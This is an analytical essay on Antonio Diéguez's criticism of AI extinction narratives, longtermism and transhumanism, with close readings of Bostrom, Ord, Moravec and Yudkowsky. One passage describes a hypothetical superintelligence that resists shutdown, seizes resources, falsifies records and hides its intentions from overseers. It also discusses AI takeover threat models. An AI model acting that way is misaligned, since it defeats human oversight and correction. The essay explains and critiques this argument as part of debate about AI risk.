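# Antonio Diéguez on AI risk and the criticism of extinction narratives

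## Diéguez and the ideas he argues against

Antonio Diéguez is a Spanish philosopher of science and a leading critic of transhumanism in the Spanish-speaking world. He took his doctorate at the University of Málaga in 1987, later returned to complete three years of biology, and has been professor of logic and philosophy of science there since 2010. According to his *Curriculum Vitae Abreviado* (2025), he first worked on scientific realism (roughly, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true) and on the evolution of animal minds. In 2024 he and the political scientist Manuel Arias Maldonado began a four-year project on existential risks, technology and politics, funded by Spain's science ministry.

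Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change the human condition radically, even to the point of creating posthumans. These are beings so altered by genetic editing or by merging with machines that they no longer belong to our species. Diéguez examined transhumanism in *Transhumanismo* (2017) and again in *Cuerpos inadecuados* ("Inadequate Bodies", 2021). He criticizes it, but he accepts the benefits of biotechnology and even its possible use to enhance human beings. *Pensar la tecnología* ("Thinking about Technology", 2024) is broader. According to a review by Juan Santos (2025), it opposes technological determinism, the idea that nobody can alter the course of technology, and then discusses democracy, transhumanism and biotechnology.

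Diéguez told Catalán (2025), in *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, that AI is very beneficial, in medicine for instance, but that it already harms privacy and authors' rights, among other things, and that governments should regulate it. Nobody knows whether a superintelligent machine would end humanity or save it, and Diéguez (2026), in *El apocalipsis*, gives very little value to confident predictions of either outcome. He also suspects that the apocalyptic talk from Silicon Valley is partly marketing, which helps companies attract capital and resist regulation.

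Most of the philosophers Diéguez opposes have worked at Oxford, and their ideas have a following in the technology industry. Their argument starts from a claim about how much the future is worth, rather than from AI.

### Existential risk

The central concept is existential risk, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a threat that would end humanity prematurely or permanently destroy most of its potential for a good future. Besides extinction, the definition covers a civilisation that collapses or stagnates for good, reaches the height of its technology but uses it badly, or reaches a good state and later ruins it. A nuclear war that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

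"Humanity" also has an unusual meaning here. Bostrom uses it to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants changed themselves until they could no longer interbreed with us, he thinks this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He adds that permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, a healthy and peaceful world that permanently renounced the posthuman could count as a disaster. Many people who worry about extinction would not expect the concept to include this.

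Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the British philosopher Derek Parfit to show why extinction differs from other disasters. Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people see it the other way round. He argued that only the second war would prevent all later generations from existing, and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old while the Earth may stay habitable for another billion.

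### Longtermism, weak and strong

Longtermism (*largoplacismo* in Spanish) turns this thought into a general view about what matters. According to Martínez Suárez (2023), in *La responsabilidad de tener el futuro de la humanidad en nuestras manos*, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill coined the word in 2017. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill defined it as the idea that improving the distant future is "a key moral priority of our time". This is the weak form, which treats the far future as one major concern among others. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism in nearly the same words in *Essays on Longtermism*.

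Hilary Greaves and MacAskill go much further with the strong form, the claim that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper separates an axiological version, about which actions have most value, from a deontic version, about what we ought to do. A person could accept the first and reject the second, for instance by holding that duties to people now alive come before any sum of good consequences. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) try to connect the two by arguing that morality requires us to make the effort because the benefits are so large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small. The actions they propose include reducing the risk of extinction, preventing climate change, guiding the development of AI and investing money for later use.

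Both forms assume that when a person lives makes no moral difference. Ord argues that people do not matter less for living in a distant century, just as they do not matter less for living far away. Terán Pintos (2024), in *La importancia del futuro lejano*, defends longtermism on this basis. He argues that it is not only for consequentialists, who judge acts solely by their results, because any theory that gives some weight to consequences has a reason to care about the long run. He also points out that the interests of present and future people usually do not conflict, since acting well now, for example by opposing discrimination, tends to improve the future too. This is a fair defence of the weak form, but the strong form must also hold when those interests do conflict, and its defenders need numbers to support it in those cases.

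### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the number of future human lives leaves out space travel and computer minds. It assumes that the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and can sustainably support a billion people at any one time. That gives 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of roughly a hundred years each.

Now suppose that some action cuts the risk of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point. A millionth is 10^-6 and a percentage point is 10^-2, so the cut is 10^-8, or one chance in a hundred million. The expected value of the action is the size of the prize multiplied by the change in probability:

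10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

The tiny reduction is therefore worth a hundred million lives. Including minds that run on computers raises the estimate of the possible future to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gives that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right and still values a cut in risk of just 10^-20 at 10^20 lives (a hundred billion times a billion), although his inputs multiply out to 10^30. He writes that one might conclude that the smallest reduction in existential risk outweighs any "ordinary" good, even the certain rescue of a billion people.

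Bostrom's result depends on the assumption that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who counted only the people now alive, about eight billion, would value the same 10^-8 cut in risk at about eighty lives. Bostrom also assumes that value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. If value depended instead on how well people live on average, the figure of 10^16 would not matter.

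The treatment of probability is harder to defend. Bostrom concedes that no rigorous statistical method yields precise probabilities for the more speculative dangers, but he denies that a risk is negligible because we cannot quantify it. If you cannot tell whether a cave houses a hungry lion, you have good reason to stay out. And when a scientific analysis finds that some disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the analysis is seriously flawed may well be greater than the estimated risk. These are sound reasons for not treating an unknown risk as zero, but they do not explain how anyone could know that a particular grant or law lowers the risk by 10^-8 rather than raising it by the same amount. With stakes of this size, a mistake in the eighth decimal place changes a gain of a hundred million lives into an equal loss.

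The calculation gives a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of securing the whole future the same expected value as saving a hundred million people for certain. A person may accept that result and still reasonably refuse the gamble.

Bostrom describes his framework as a simplified version of one class of moral theories. He draws from it a rule of thumb that he calls maxipok (maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe). He also lists grounds for preventing extinction that need no arithmetic, such as loyalty to the shared human project, an idea he takes from the philosopher Robert Adams, and a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These grounds appeal to many people who would reject the calculation, but they only support caring about human survival alongside other things, not giving it priority over everything else.

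### Ord's estimates

Bostrom's argument works for any existential risk. To rank the risks, and to put AI at the top, one needs an estimate for each. In *The Precipice* (2020) Toby Ord gave the best-known set, for existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
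| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord thinks AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and that it accounts for more than half of the total risk. He counts a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers as an existential catastrophe, so his "1 in 10" for AI covers more than the chance that AI kills everyone.

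The figures are Ord's own judgements. They aren't calculated from past cases, as an insurer's estimates of fire risk are. Ord warns readers not to take them as completely objective or precise. He offers them as a guide to the right order of magnitude and says each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, whose author worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, praises the book but suggests that even this is too confident, because on such questions one may not know the order of magnitude.

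Four years later, in *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) wrote that climate risk had fallen thanks to progress on emissions and better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds to them. Nuclear risk had risen with the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. The COVID-19 pandemic had exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development. On AI he found a mixed picture, as the field had moved from systems that learn by trial and reward towards language models. The one-in-ten figure that Diéguez cites in 2026 dates from 2020.

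Ord's total also bears on Bostrom's calculation, because a risk that high would make prevention less valuable if it persisted. If humanity faced a one-in-six risk in every century, it could expect to survive only about five more. With a billion people in each, that makes five billion future lives instead of 10^16, and the 10^-8 cut would be worth about fifty lives. The figure of a hundred million lives therefore holds only if the danger passes. Ord believes that it can. The "Precipice" of his title is the present period, in which humanity runs a high risk of destroying itself. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect safety afterwards. Self-sustaining colonies in space would survive a disaster on one planet, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers would help people to foresee trouble. The value of reducing risk now depends on these forecasts about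 technology as heavily as on any moral premise.

### Why a superintelligence might be dangerous

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual field. Some writers expect it to arrive through the singularity, the predicted moment when machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change in ways no one can forecast. The fear is that such a system would be extremely capable and have goals that differ from ours.

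A superintelligence could threaten humanity without hating anyone. If training left a system with the goal of raising a company's recorded profits, for example, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because the profits would stop rising. It would also have a reason to acquire more money and computing power, and falsifying the records might work better than running the business well. Almost any goal would give it similar reasons. Engineers can notice and correct such a fault in a weak system, but a superintelligence could foresee the correction, hide its intentions and outmanoeuvre the people in charge, who might not get a second chance. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value, and on this argument the builders must achieve it before the system becomes too capable to correct.

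Ord focuses mostly on a takeover of this sort because he finds it the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing more power to machines. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he does not make clear whether his one-in-ten estimate includes these other risks.

People who accept the argument disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2026), in *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos*, the Spanish edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a stop to the race towards superintelligence. Bostrom set out the danger in *Superintelligence* (2014) and, ten years later, described life after AI development goes well in *Deep Utopia*. Diéguez told Catalán that in *Superintelligence* the machine is practically impossible to control and human extinction is the probable result, while in *Deep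 Utopia* an aligned AI solves all our problems and leaves us in a kind of paradise on Earth.

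## From the early papers to 2020: machine successors and the Oxford interview

In *Milenarismo tecnológico*, published thirteen years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Diéguez (2001) criticized a group of American scientists who expected intelligent robots to replace humanity and mostly looked forward to it. He found the objections of philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle to the possibility of such robots plausible but not decisive, so he assumed that machines more intelligent than people would one day exist and asked whether our extinction would follow.

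His title means "technological millenarianism". Millenarianism originally meant the Christian belief that Christ will return and rule a perfected world for a thousand years. John Bozeman had already applied the word to technology in a 1997 chapter, "Technological Millenarianism in the United States". Susannah Crockford draws on that chapter in CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in a dictionary of apocalyptic movements. Diéguez doesn't cite Bozeman, but he refers to another book from 1997, David Noble's *The Religion of Technology*.

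### The robots that would inherit the Earth

Edward Fredkin, who managed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ranked the arrival of AI alongside the creation of the universe and the appearance of life. He found it hard to imagine that a machine millions of times smarter than any person would remain our slave, and thought such machines might keep us as pets. The astronomer Robert Jastrow wrote in 1981 that computers would begin to compete with us in 1995. At first both sides would benefit, because computers would serve our needs and we would maintain and reproduce them. Later they would no longer need us, and Jastrow saw no way out except to transfer human minds into computers.

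Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the fullest account of machine successors. In the mid-1980s he compared the best robots to insects and thought human-level robots unlikely but possible within ten years. He expected such robots to occupy our ecological niche and threaten our existence even if they meant well. He still opposed stopping the research, because he thought any country that stopped would fall to its rivals, and that humanity would die out anyway if everyone stopped. The prospect did not sadden him, since he saw the robots as our "mind children", who would preserve our culture. In 2000 he again compared robots to insects, but he expected them to surpass us before 2050 and people to live much like comfortable pensioners. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, also hoped to escape death by becoming a computer. He proposed to solve the resulting overpopulation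 by making people smaller or sending them into space.

Diéguez warned that these men did not speak for computer scientists in general. He suspected them of seeking publicity for a field that needed a lot of money, a suspicion he now has about Silicon Valley, but he thought their claims deserved examination whatever the motive. He also thought millenarian belief explained their indifference to the suffering they predicted, because almost any sacrifice looks justified if it helps bring about a perfect age. He added that such prophecies had been failing for more than a thousand years.

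That record is a good reason to distrust prophets, but it doesn't show whether a particular technology is dangerous. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, the sociologist James Hughes (2008), himself a transhumanist, accepted that millennial habits of thought affect how people judge risks to the species. According to *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), he wanted people to recognise these habits so that they could tell well-founded warnings from the rest. The habits he named were utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalism and the belief that one's own group will save the world. Moravec showed at least the optimism and the fatalism. Diéguez returned to the theme in 2026, by which time the technology magnates themselves were talking about salvation.

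### Would robots compete with us?

Diéguez doubted that the problem would arise at all, because he expected the market to prefer robots that did one job well. If general-purpose robots did appear, at least three conditions would have to hold before they could drive us to extinction:

- They would need both the ability and the desire to preserve and reproduce themselves.
- They would have to manage without people, which meant finding their own energy, setting their own goals and having some degree of self-awareness.
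- They would have to use largely the same resources as we do.

Moravec took the first two for granted and did not discuss the third. Even real competition, Diéguez went on, seldom ends with one species eliminating the other. He used the Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists use to describe two species that compete for resources. Let K₁ be the number of humans the environment could support if there were no robots, and K₂ the number of robots it could support if there were no humans. Let α₁₂ be the harm that one robot does to the human population, measured against the harm done by one extra human, and let α₂₁ be the reverse. Robots are certain to eliminate humans only if

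α₁₂ > K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ < K₂/K₁

Suppose the Earth could support ten billion people or a hundred billion robots. The robots would win if each of them hindered us more than a tenth as much as an extra person does, and each person hindered the robots less than ten extra robots would. How fast the robots multiply makes no difference. With other values, the humans win, the two coexist, or the result depends on the starting numbers.

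Diéguez conceded that robots would easily meet both conditions if they were much stronger competitors and far more numerous. But he argued that nobody can know the values, so all four outcomes remain open. This is a sound reply to Moravec's confidence. It does not support Diéguez's statement, early in the paper, that such predictions describe very remote possibilities at best, because someone who cannot estimate the values cannot know that extinction is unlikely either.

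He also argued that the more robots differed from us, the less they would want what we need. Oxygen and water vapour would corrode them, and energy is easier to collect in space. They might therefore leave us behind, as a farmer who moves to town leaves the mice in his old barn. But a species can destroy another without wanting its niche, as people have done to animals by clearing forests for farmland.

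### Copies, excuses and a distraction

Moravec's offer of immortality rested on the idea that a person is a pattern, so a perfect copy of the pattern is the same person. He pointed out that our bodies replace their atoms over the years and we remain ourselves. Diéguez answered that this is change within one body, not a move to another. A machine could have the same kinds of thoughts as a person, just as two people can hold the same belief, but there would still be two thinkers. He borrowed a story from the philosophers Andrew Brook and Robert Stainton. You go to a clinic that will put your mind into a new body and destroy the old one. The copying works, but the power fails before the machine destroys your old body, and an attendant asks you to lie down again so that he can finish. Diéguez doubted that anyone, including Moravec and Minsky, would agree.

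Diéguez found only two reasons given for building our own replacements. One was that worse people would do it if we did not, which he called morally unacceptable. The other was that nobody can stop technological progress, which he thought plainly false because public opposition and other social pressures have halted many technologies. The worry about rivals deserves a fuller answer than he gave. A country that stops alone may lose ground, which is a reason to seek agreements with other countries.

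Diéguez ended the paper by claiming that apocalyptic talk distracts from more immediate dangers of computers. He wrote that people were coming to depend on machines for important decisions, accepting the technology's purposes without question and losing track of who was responsible for what. He gave no evidence that apocalyptic talk had displaced these concerns, and in 2001 few people outside the field had heard of it.

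### Kurzweil, Bostrom and the singularity

Around 2016, in *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafío posthumano*, Diéguez criticised the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects a machine to match human intelligence in 2029 and the singularity to follow in about 2045. Kurzweil generalised from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Diéguez objected that nothing in physics requires this doubling, that all known exponential growth eventually levels off, and that the chip industry was about to admit that Moore's law was ending. Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over whenever an old one stalls. Diéguez replied that this succession must also end at some point, and that nobody knows whether it will end before machines can take control.

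Diéguez also argued that more computing power does not mean more intelligence. IBM's Watson had won a television quiz and AlphaGo had beaten human champions at the board game Go, but each was useless outside its field. He saw no great theoretical advance behind deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. He ended by citing the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thought true AI was logically possible but wholly implausible because we have no idea how to begin building it.

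Diéguez nevertheless accepted the central point of the people he was criticising, that nobody had shown superintelligence to be impossible and that an autonomous one would probably be bad for us. He feared that such a machine would be indifferent to us rather than malevolent, a concern that counters his own 2001 argument about separate niches. He advised confining AI to particular tasks and permanently abandoning general AI. This goes further than regulation and is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares now ask for. It also resembles Bostrom's case for caution, but does not rely on calculations that multiply future lives.

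Diéguez treated Bostrom with more respect than he did Kurzweil. He praised Bostrom for admitting that a superintelligence would threaten our existence, and for refusing to offer mind-uploading as an escape. He took *Superintelligence* to imply that people would be safe only if the machine had come to care about human interests, which he thought unlikely in a being whose body, history and emotions, if it had any, were so remote from ours. He objected to Bostrom's forecast that superintelligence would arrive fairly soon and suddenly. Kurzweil expected the same, and Diéguez thought both relied more on visions of the future than on data.

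### What AI progress has overtaken

Jastrow and Moravec's predictions for 1995 were wrong by decades, and several of Diéguez's doubts have also proved wrong. By December 2026 a single model can write software, hold a conversation on almost any subject and solve mathematical problems that had defeated specialists. The claim that AI works only in narrow fields is therefore outdated, and Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 no longer looks reckless. The market came to favour general-purpose systems, contrary to what Diéguez expected in 2001. These systems are also used for much creative work, which he had suggested might stay with humans while robots took the repetitive jobs. Much of the progress came from the computing power and data that he thought insufficient in 2016, and the slowing of Moore's law did not prevent it because companies bought far more chips.

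Diéguez (2019) wrote in *¿Podremos vencer a la muerte?* that nobody knows what awaits us beyond two or three decades, and his own doubts about general AI lasted less than a decade.

Diéguez himself has revised his view of autonomy, which he tied to self-awareness in 2001. Diéguez (2023) wrote that we already have machines that are autonomous in a certain sense, such as weapons that select their own targets, and that AI can work very well without consciousness. AI systems still don't meet his older requirement that robots survive without us, since they depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Advances in AI also won't make a copy of a person the same person, or make "someone worse would do it" a good excuse.

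### The interview with Anders Sandberg

In the spring of 2015 Diéguez was a visiting researcher in Oxford, where he met Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, had led the Swedish Transhumanist Association and written several papers with Bostrom. Diéguez gave him a written questionnaire, so he could not press him on a reply, and received the answers within ten days. The journal *Contrastes* published them five years later as *Looking to the future of technology and human being* (Sandberg and Diéguez, 2020).

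Diéguez asked Sandberg about a 2012 paper in which Sandberg and two colleagues considered modifying people so that they would do less damage to the climate. Diéguez suggested that one could object, "as the ecologists argue", that we should change our economic and political systems first. Sandberg said the paper was meant to test that priority. He argued that if political change is better than engineering the climate because it is closer to the causes, then changing human beings should be better still, because they are even closer. Few ecologists would accept this, so he concluded that they need some other reason for putting political change first.

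Sandberg then ranked existential risks above climate change. He wrote that existential risks have "overwhelming moral importance", whereas climate change is likely only to make future lives worse and is therefore "important, but not overridingly important". In a footnote, he concedes a low but real chance that climate change is an existential threat, which would make it one among others, like nuclear war. This concession weakens his ranking more than he acknowledges. Ord later rated climate change as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. If the size of the stakes makes nuclear war overwhelmingly important, it does the same for climate change. Ranking them requires asking how much a given effort would reduce each risk, which Sandberg does not do.

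Diéguez came closest to giving his own view when he asked about adapting human bodies to a damaged planet. He suggested that this would mean accepting that we need not change our way of life, which sounded to him "quite conservative". Sandberg replied that a measure should be judged by whether it works and by its cost and risk, not by whether it reaches the root cause. He gave the example of vaccines, which protect people without eradicating the germ. He said most transhumanists would prefer a healthy planet and regard tougher bodies as a backup.

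Diéguez was more guarded about poverty. "It has been said", he wrote, that transhumanism hides a lack of attention to hunger, poverty and injustice. He supposed that Sandberg would find the charge unfair, and mentioned that the institute took part in humanitarian work. Sandberg answered that transhumanists hold many political views and that some are selfish. He added that spending everything on the present could leave important risks unaddressed and important opportunities missed.

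Sandberg's example was the mobile phone, which at first was little more than a toy for rich executives. Its price fell as it spread in the West, and by 2015 cheap smartphones were bringing banking and uncensored information to poor countries. Sandberg claimed that the effect would have been far smaller if people had spent the money for those early phones on poverty instead.

He gave no figures and no source. Checking the claim would require knowing how much early buyers spent, how much good that money could have done at the time if spent on vaccines or food, and how much later cheap phones would have come without those buyers. The executives were also spending their own money on something they wanted, and nobody was choosing between handsets and famine relief. Sandberg picked a technology he already knew had succeeded, and he admits that not every innovation turns out so well. Above all,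 the example has little to do with existential risk. Phone companies learned within a few years whether their product worked, but someone who pays to make extinction slightly less likely may never find out whether the money did any good. At most, the story shows that luxuries sometimes end up helping the poor. It is a fair reply to anyone who would spend everything on present needs, but the critics Diéguez cited only wanted those needs to come first.

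Sandberg also answered the argument about copies, though nobody had put it to him. Personal identity "might be overrated as a guide", he wrote, and it may matter more that the future is full of beings with meaningful lives than that some of them are continuations of us. This gives up what Moravec promised his readers but keeps a case for posthumans that Diéguez's 2001 argument doesn't address.

### What Diéguez asserted in 2020

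Diéguez (2020) gave his own opinion in *La función ideológica del transhumanismo y algunos de sus presupuestos*, an article from the same year. He described transhumanism, in some of its most popular versions, as a millenarian ideology that promises redemption through technology. He called it an escape for a few and a smokescreen for everyone else, and wrote that it distracts people from real and urgent problems with the development of technology. This charge is narrower than the one he had put to Sandberg, which concerned the neglect of hunger and poverty. He also saw commercial interests behind transhumanism. For instance, if regulators agreed to class ageing as a disease, companies could test treatments against it and sell them in an enormous market.

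The article names Sandberg and Bostrom among the enthusiasts. It lists technological determinism among the assumptions common in transhumanist writing, though it notes that not every transhumanist shares them all. Diéguez writes in his introduction to the interview that Sandberg, for one, does not treat the future as predetermined and believes it is in our hands. Both men think people can steer technology, but in 2020 Diéguez worried about who would steer it, because private companies were developing a growing share of the most powerful technologies with private money and beyond public control.

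## 2025 and 2026: the case against extinction narratives

In February 2026 the magazine *Letras Libres* published "El apocalipsis: modelos actualizados" ("The Apocalypse: Updated Models"), Diéguez's fullest case against extinction narratives. He finds the same ideas earlier in Russian cosmism, a movement of the late nineteenth century, in the first writings on the singularity around 1960, and in Moravec. He thinks the difference now is that their promoters in Silicon Valley hold great power and use the ideas for political ends. The essay is a four-page polemic, and some of its claims have much better support than others. Diéguez had made several of these claims a few months earlier, sometimes more carefully, in his interview with Catalán.

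### Forecasts nobody can make

Diéguez complains that prophets of doom speak too confidently about what nobody knows. He values their predictions as little as those in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He adds that people who imagine the future are tempted to make it very good or very bad, and that nobody bothers to predict that things will stay much the same. If so, the forecasts that reach the public are an unrepresentative sample and readers should discount them, although nobody knows that things will stay much the same either.

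Two outcomes can matter differently to a decision even when we know equally little about both. Someone who has no idea whether a mushroom is delicious or deadly should leave it alone, because dying is far worse than missing a meal. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this kind of thinking to AI. Its title refers to the principle that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Its author was replying to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today, and asked why we should not care about both.

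Diéguez knows this reasoning, and writes that longtermists such as Ord would insist on taking the danger seriously even if it were far less likely than Ord's one in ten. But he doesn't answer them beyond calling Ord's calculations *abracadabrantes* (roughly, "preposterous"). He could have replied that if tiny chances of enormous losses had to be taken seriously, anyone could demand obedience by inventing a story with high enough stakes. That would count against Bostrom's calculations with one chance in a hundred million, but to answer Ord, Diéguez would have to show that one in ten is far too high. He could also have replied that caution about one danger takes effort away from others. He would then have to compare the dangers, and someone who thinks all such forecasts nearly worthless has little basis for doing so.

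Diéguez does compare the risks in passing, calling nuclear war, runaway climate change and a few other disasters more traditional "(and probable)" apocalypses. This is itself a forecast, and it reverses Ord's ranking of AI above nuclear war and climate change. Diéguez gives no grounds for it, though he could have pointed out that nuclear arsenals exist and the climate is already warming, while nobody has built a superintelligence. That argument would be worth making, but it would rely on evidence about particular risks rather than on everyone's ignorance of the future.

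Some of the feared catastrophes do not require a superintelligence. Diéguez himself cites Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar, who think a merely powerful AI could help someone make a lethal biological weapon or set off a nuclear attack. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats accident and misuse separately from machines that pursue their own goals. It gives the example of an AI system for designing medicines, which researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. Diéguez asks in the essay whether general AI is feasible, but the danger of misuse would remain even if it were not.

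### Bostrom's two books

Diéguez uses Bostrom as an example of a writer who swings between extremes. According to the essay, Bostrom terrified his readers in *Superintelligence* with a "supposedly definitive" analysis of an uncontrollable machine, and in *Deep Utopia* he comes close to Andreessen's optimism. Diéguez leaves out here the condition he had mentioned to Catalán, that the AI is aligned. In *Deep Utopia*, subtitled "Life and Meaning in a Solved World", Bostrom assumes success to ask what people would then live for, which is consistent with his earlier warning.

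The summary of *Superintelligence* is also too strong. Bostrom presents catastrophe as a plausible outcome if nobody prepares for it. But he spends several chapters on ways to control a superintelligent machine or give it acceptable goals, and he warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong.

Bostrom's latest work would have given Diéguez a better target. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts that superintelligence carries substantial risk and argues that people now alive may often have good reason to want it anyway. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since 170,000 people a day already die of disease, ageing and other causes. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Life expectancy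 would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the machine has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The highest acceptable risk depends mainly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, it would be one in three. The inequality also compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out waiting. When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. If the risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

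Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people here, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warned that a complete judgement would have to include other important factors. Consent is one such factor, and the surgery comparison hides it. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be gambling on behalf of eight billion people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, fears being killed in an AI apocalypse before he reaches 65, yet he finds the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". The people Diéguez groups together as apocalyptic disagree about whether to hurry or to stop.

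### Humans or their successors

Diéguez's most serious charge in the essay is a moral one, against some people in technology, business and intellectual life. He writes that they have given up on a better future for humanity and are planning a suitable end for it. In his account, they expect that all of us will disappear, that a lucky few may upload their minds into machines, and that something better will take our place. He says the longtermists of Oxford, the transhumanists and the leaders of Silicon Valley all focus on the superintelligence that would bring this about.

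His main example is a party in a San Francisco mansion that *WIRED* described in June 2025. Engineers, investors and a few philosophers discussed there how humanity would end. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson proposed building a superintelligence that could learn to do good by itself, so that we would at least leave a moral heir. Diéguez asks why we should care whether the beings that exist after us share our idea of goodness. Many people do care what happens after they die and would rather leave the world to someone decent, but they can want a good heir without agreeing to die early so that it can take over.

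Diéguez does not object to succession as such. He told Catalán that evolution will eventually replace us with another species, unless we die out first. Transhumanists want to speed this up, and he fears that without regulation a few executives will decide humanity's future for everyone.

The charge fits Johnson's proposal and Moravec, but it fits Ord and MacAskill badly. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile article in *Radical Philosophy*, recounts that the two men founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It first concentrated on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, after more capable systems have made the danger visible. Someone impatient for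 a machine successor would be unlikely to welcome such an agreement.

Diéguez has a stronger case against the theory than against these two men. He cites Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, who observes that its supporters count posthumans as part of humanity, as Bostrom's definition does. Longtermists also hold that every additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. Together these ideas give our species no special claim, so a posthuman future would be better than a human one if posthumans were happier and more numerous than we could ever be. This is a reason to replace people only if total well-being overrides every other duty, which a defender of weak longtermism can deny. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* objects instead that counting trillions of future lives makes present suffering seem insignificant, and cites Ord and MacAskill's low ranking of climate change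 as an example. That objection could be right even if neither of them wants a successor species.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a disaster for machines to replace us. Bostrom says they want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. He notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses, so they share some transhumanist hopes. But they are alarmed for people who are alive now. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that a change of policy would give him and his partner a chance to hope that a child might survive ("maybe Nina will live").

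Diéguez says that Yudkowsky asked in this article for the big AI research centres to be closed and suggested bombing those that resisted. Yudkowsky in fact called for an end to all large training runs and the closure of all large clusters of graphics processors, the chips on which companies train AI. He wanted a ceiling on computing power, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and international agreements to keep the work from moving elsewhere. He wrote that other states should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster. Diéguez leaves out the agreements and changes the target from data centres to research centres. He also leaves out the most alarming part, which is that Yudkowsky wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to accept some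 risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Diéguez told Catalán that Silicon Valley executives make their promises largely because they need venture capitalists to keep investing. This explains promises better than threats, since investors do not obviously want to hear that a product may kill them. In the essay, Diéguez explains how fear could also serve a company. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy us and an aligned one would save us, then people who say they alone can build the aligned one have an excuse to demand a free hand and can describe regulation as a dangerous delay. This account is plausible, but Diéguez quotes no executive who argues this way.

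Diéguez says more about Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a company that sells data analysis and surveillance to governments. According to the press reports Diéguez relies on, Thiel believes that the Antichrist will soon unite the nations, probably through a world government, by exploiting fear of technology and promising peace and safety. Thiel reportedly thinks faster technological progress favours the *katechon*, a power that holds the Antichrist back. Diéguez points out the irony that Thiel himself spreads talk of Armageddon and offers security in return.

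Thiel is good evidence that a rich investor can use apocalyptic warnings to oppose regulation, but his warnings differ from Yudkowsky's. Thiel fears people who warn of dangerous technology and ask for global controls. Yudkowsky's proposed treaty is close to what Thiel dreads, so the two men cannot both be examples of a single narrative that serves the industry.

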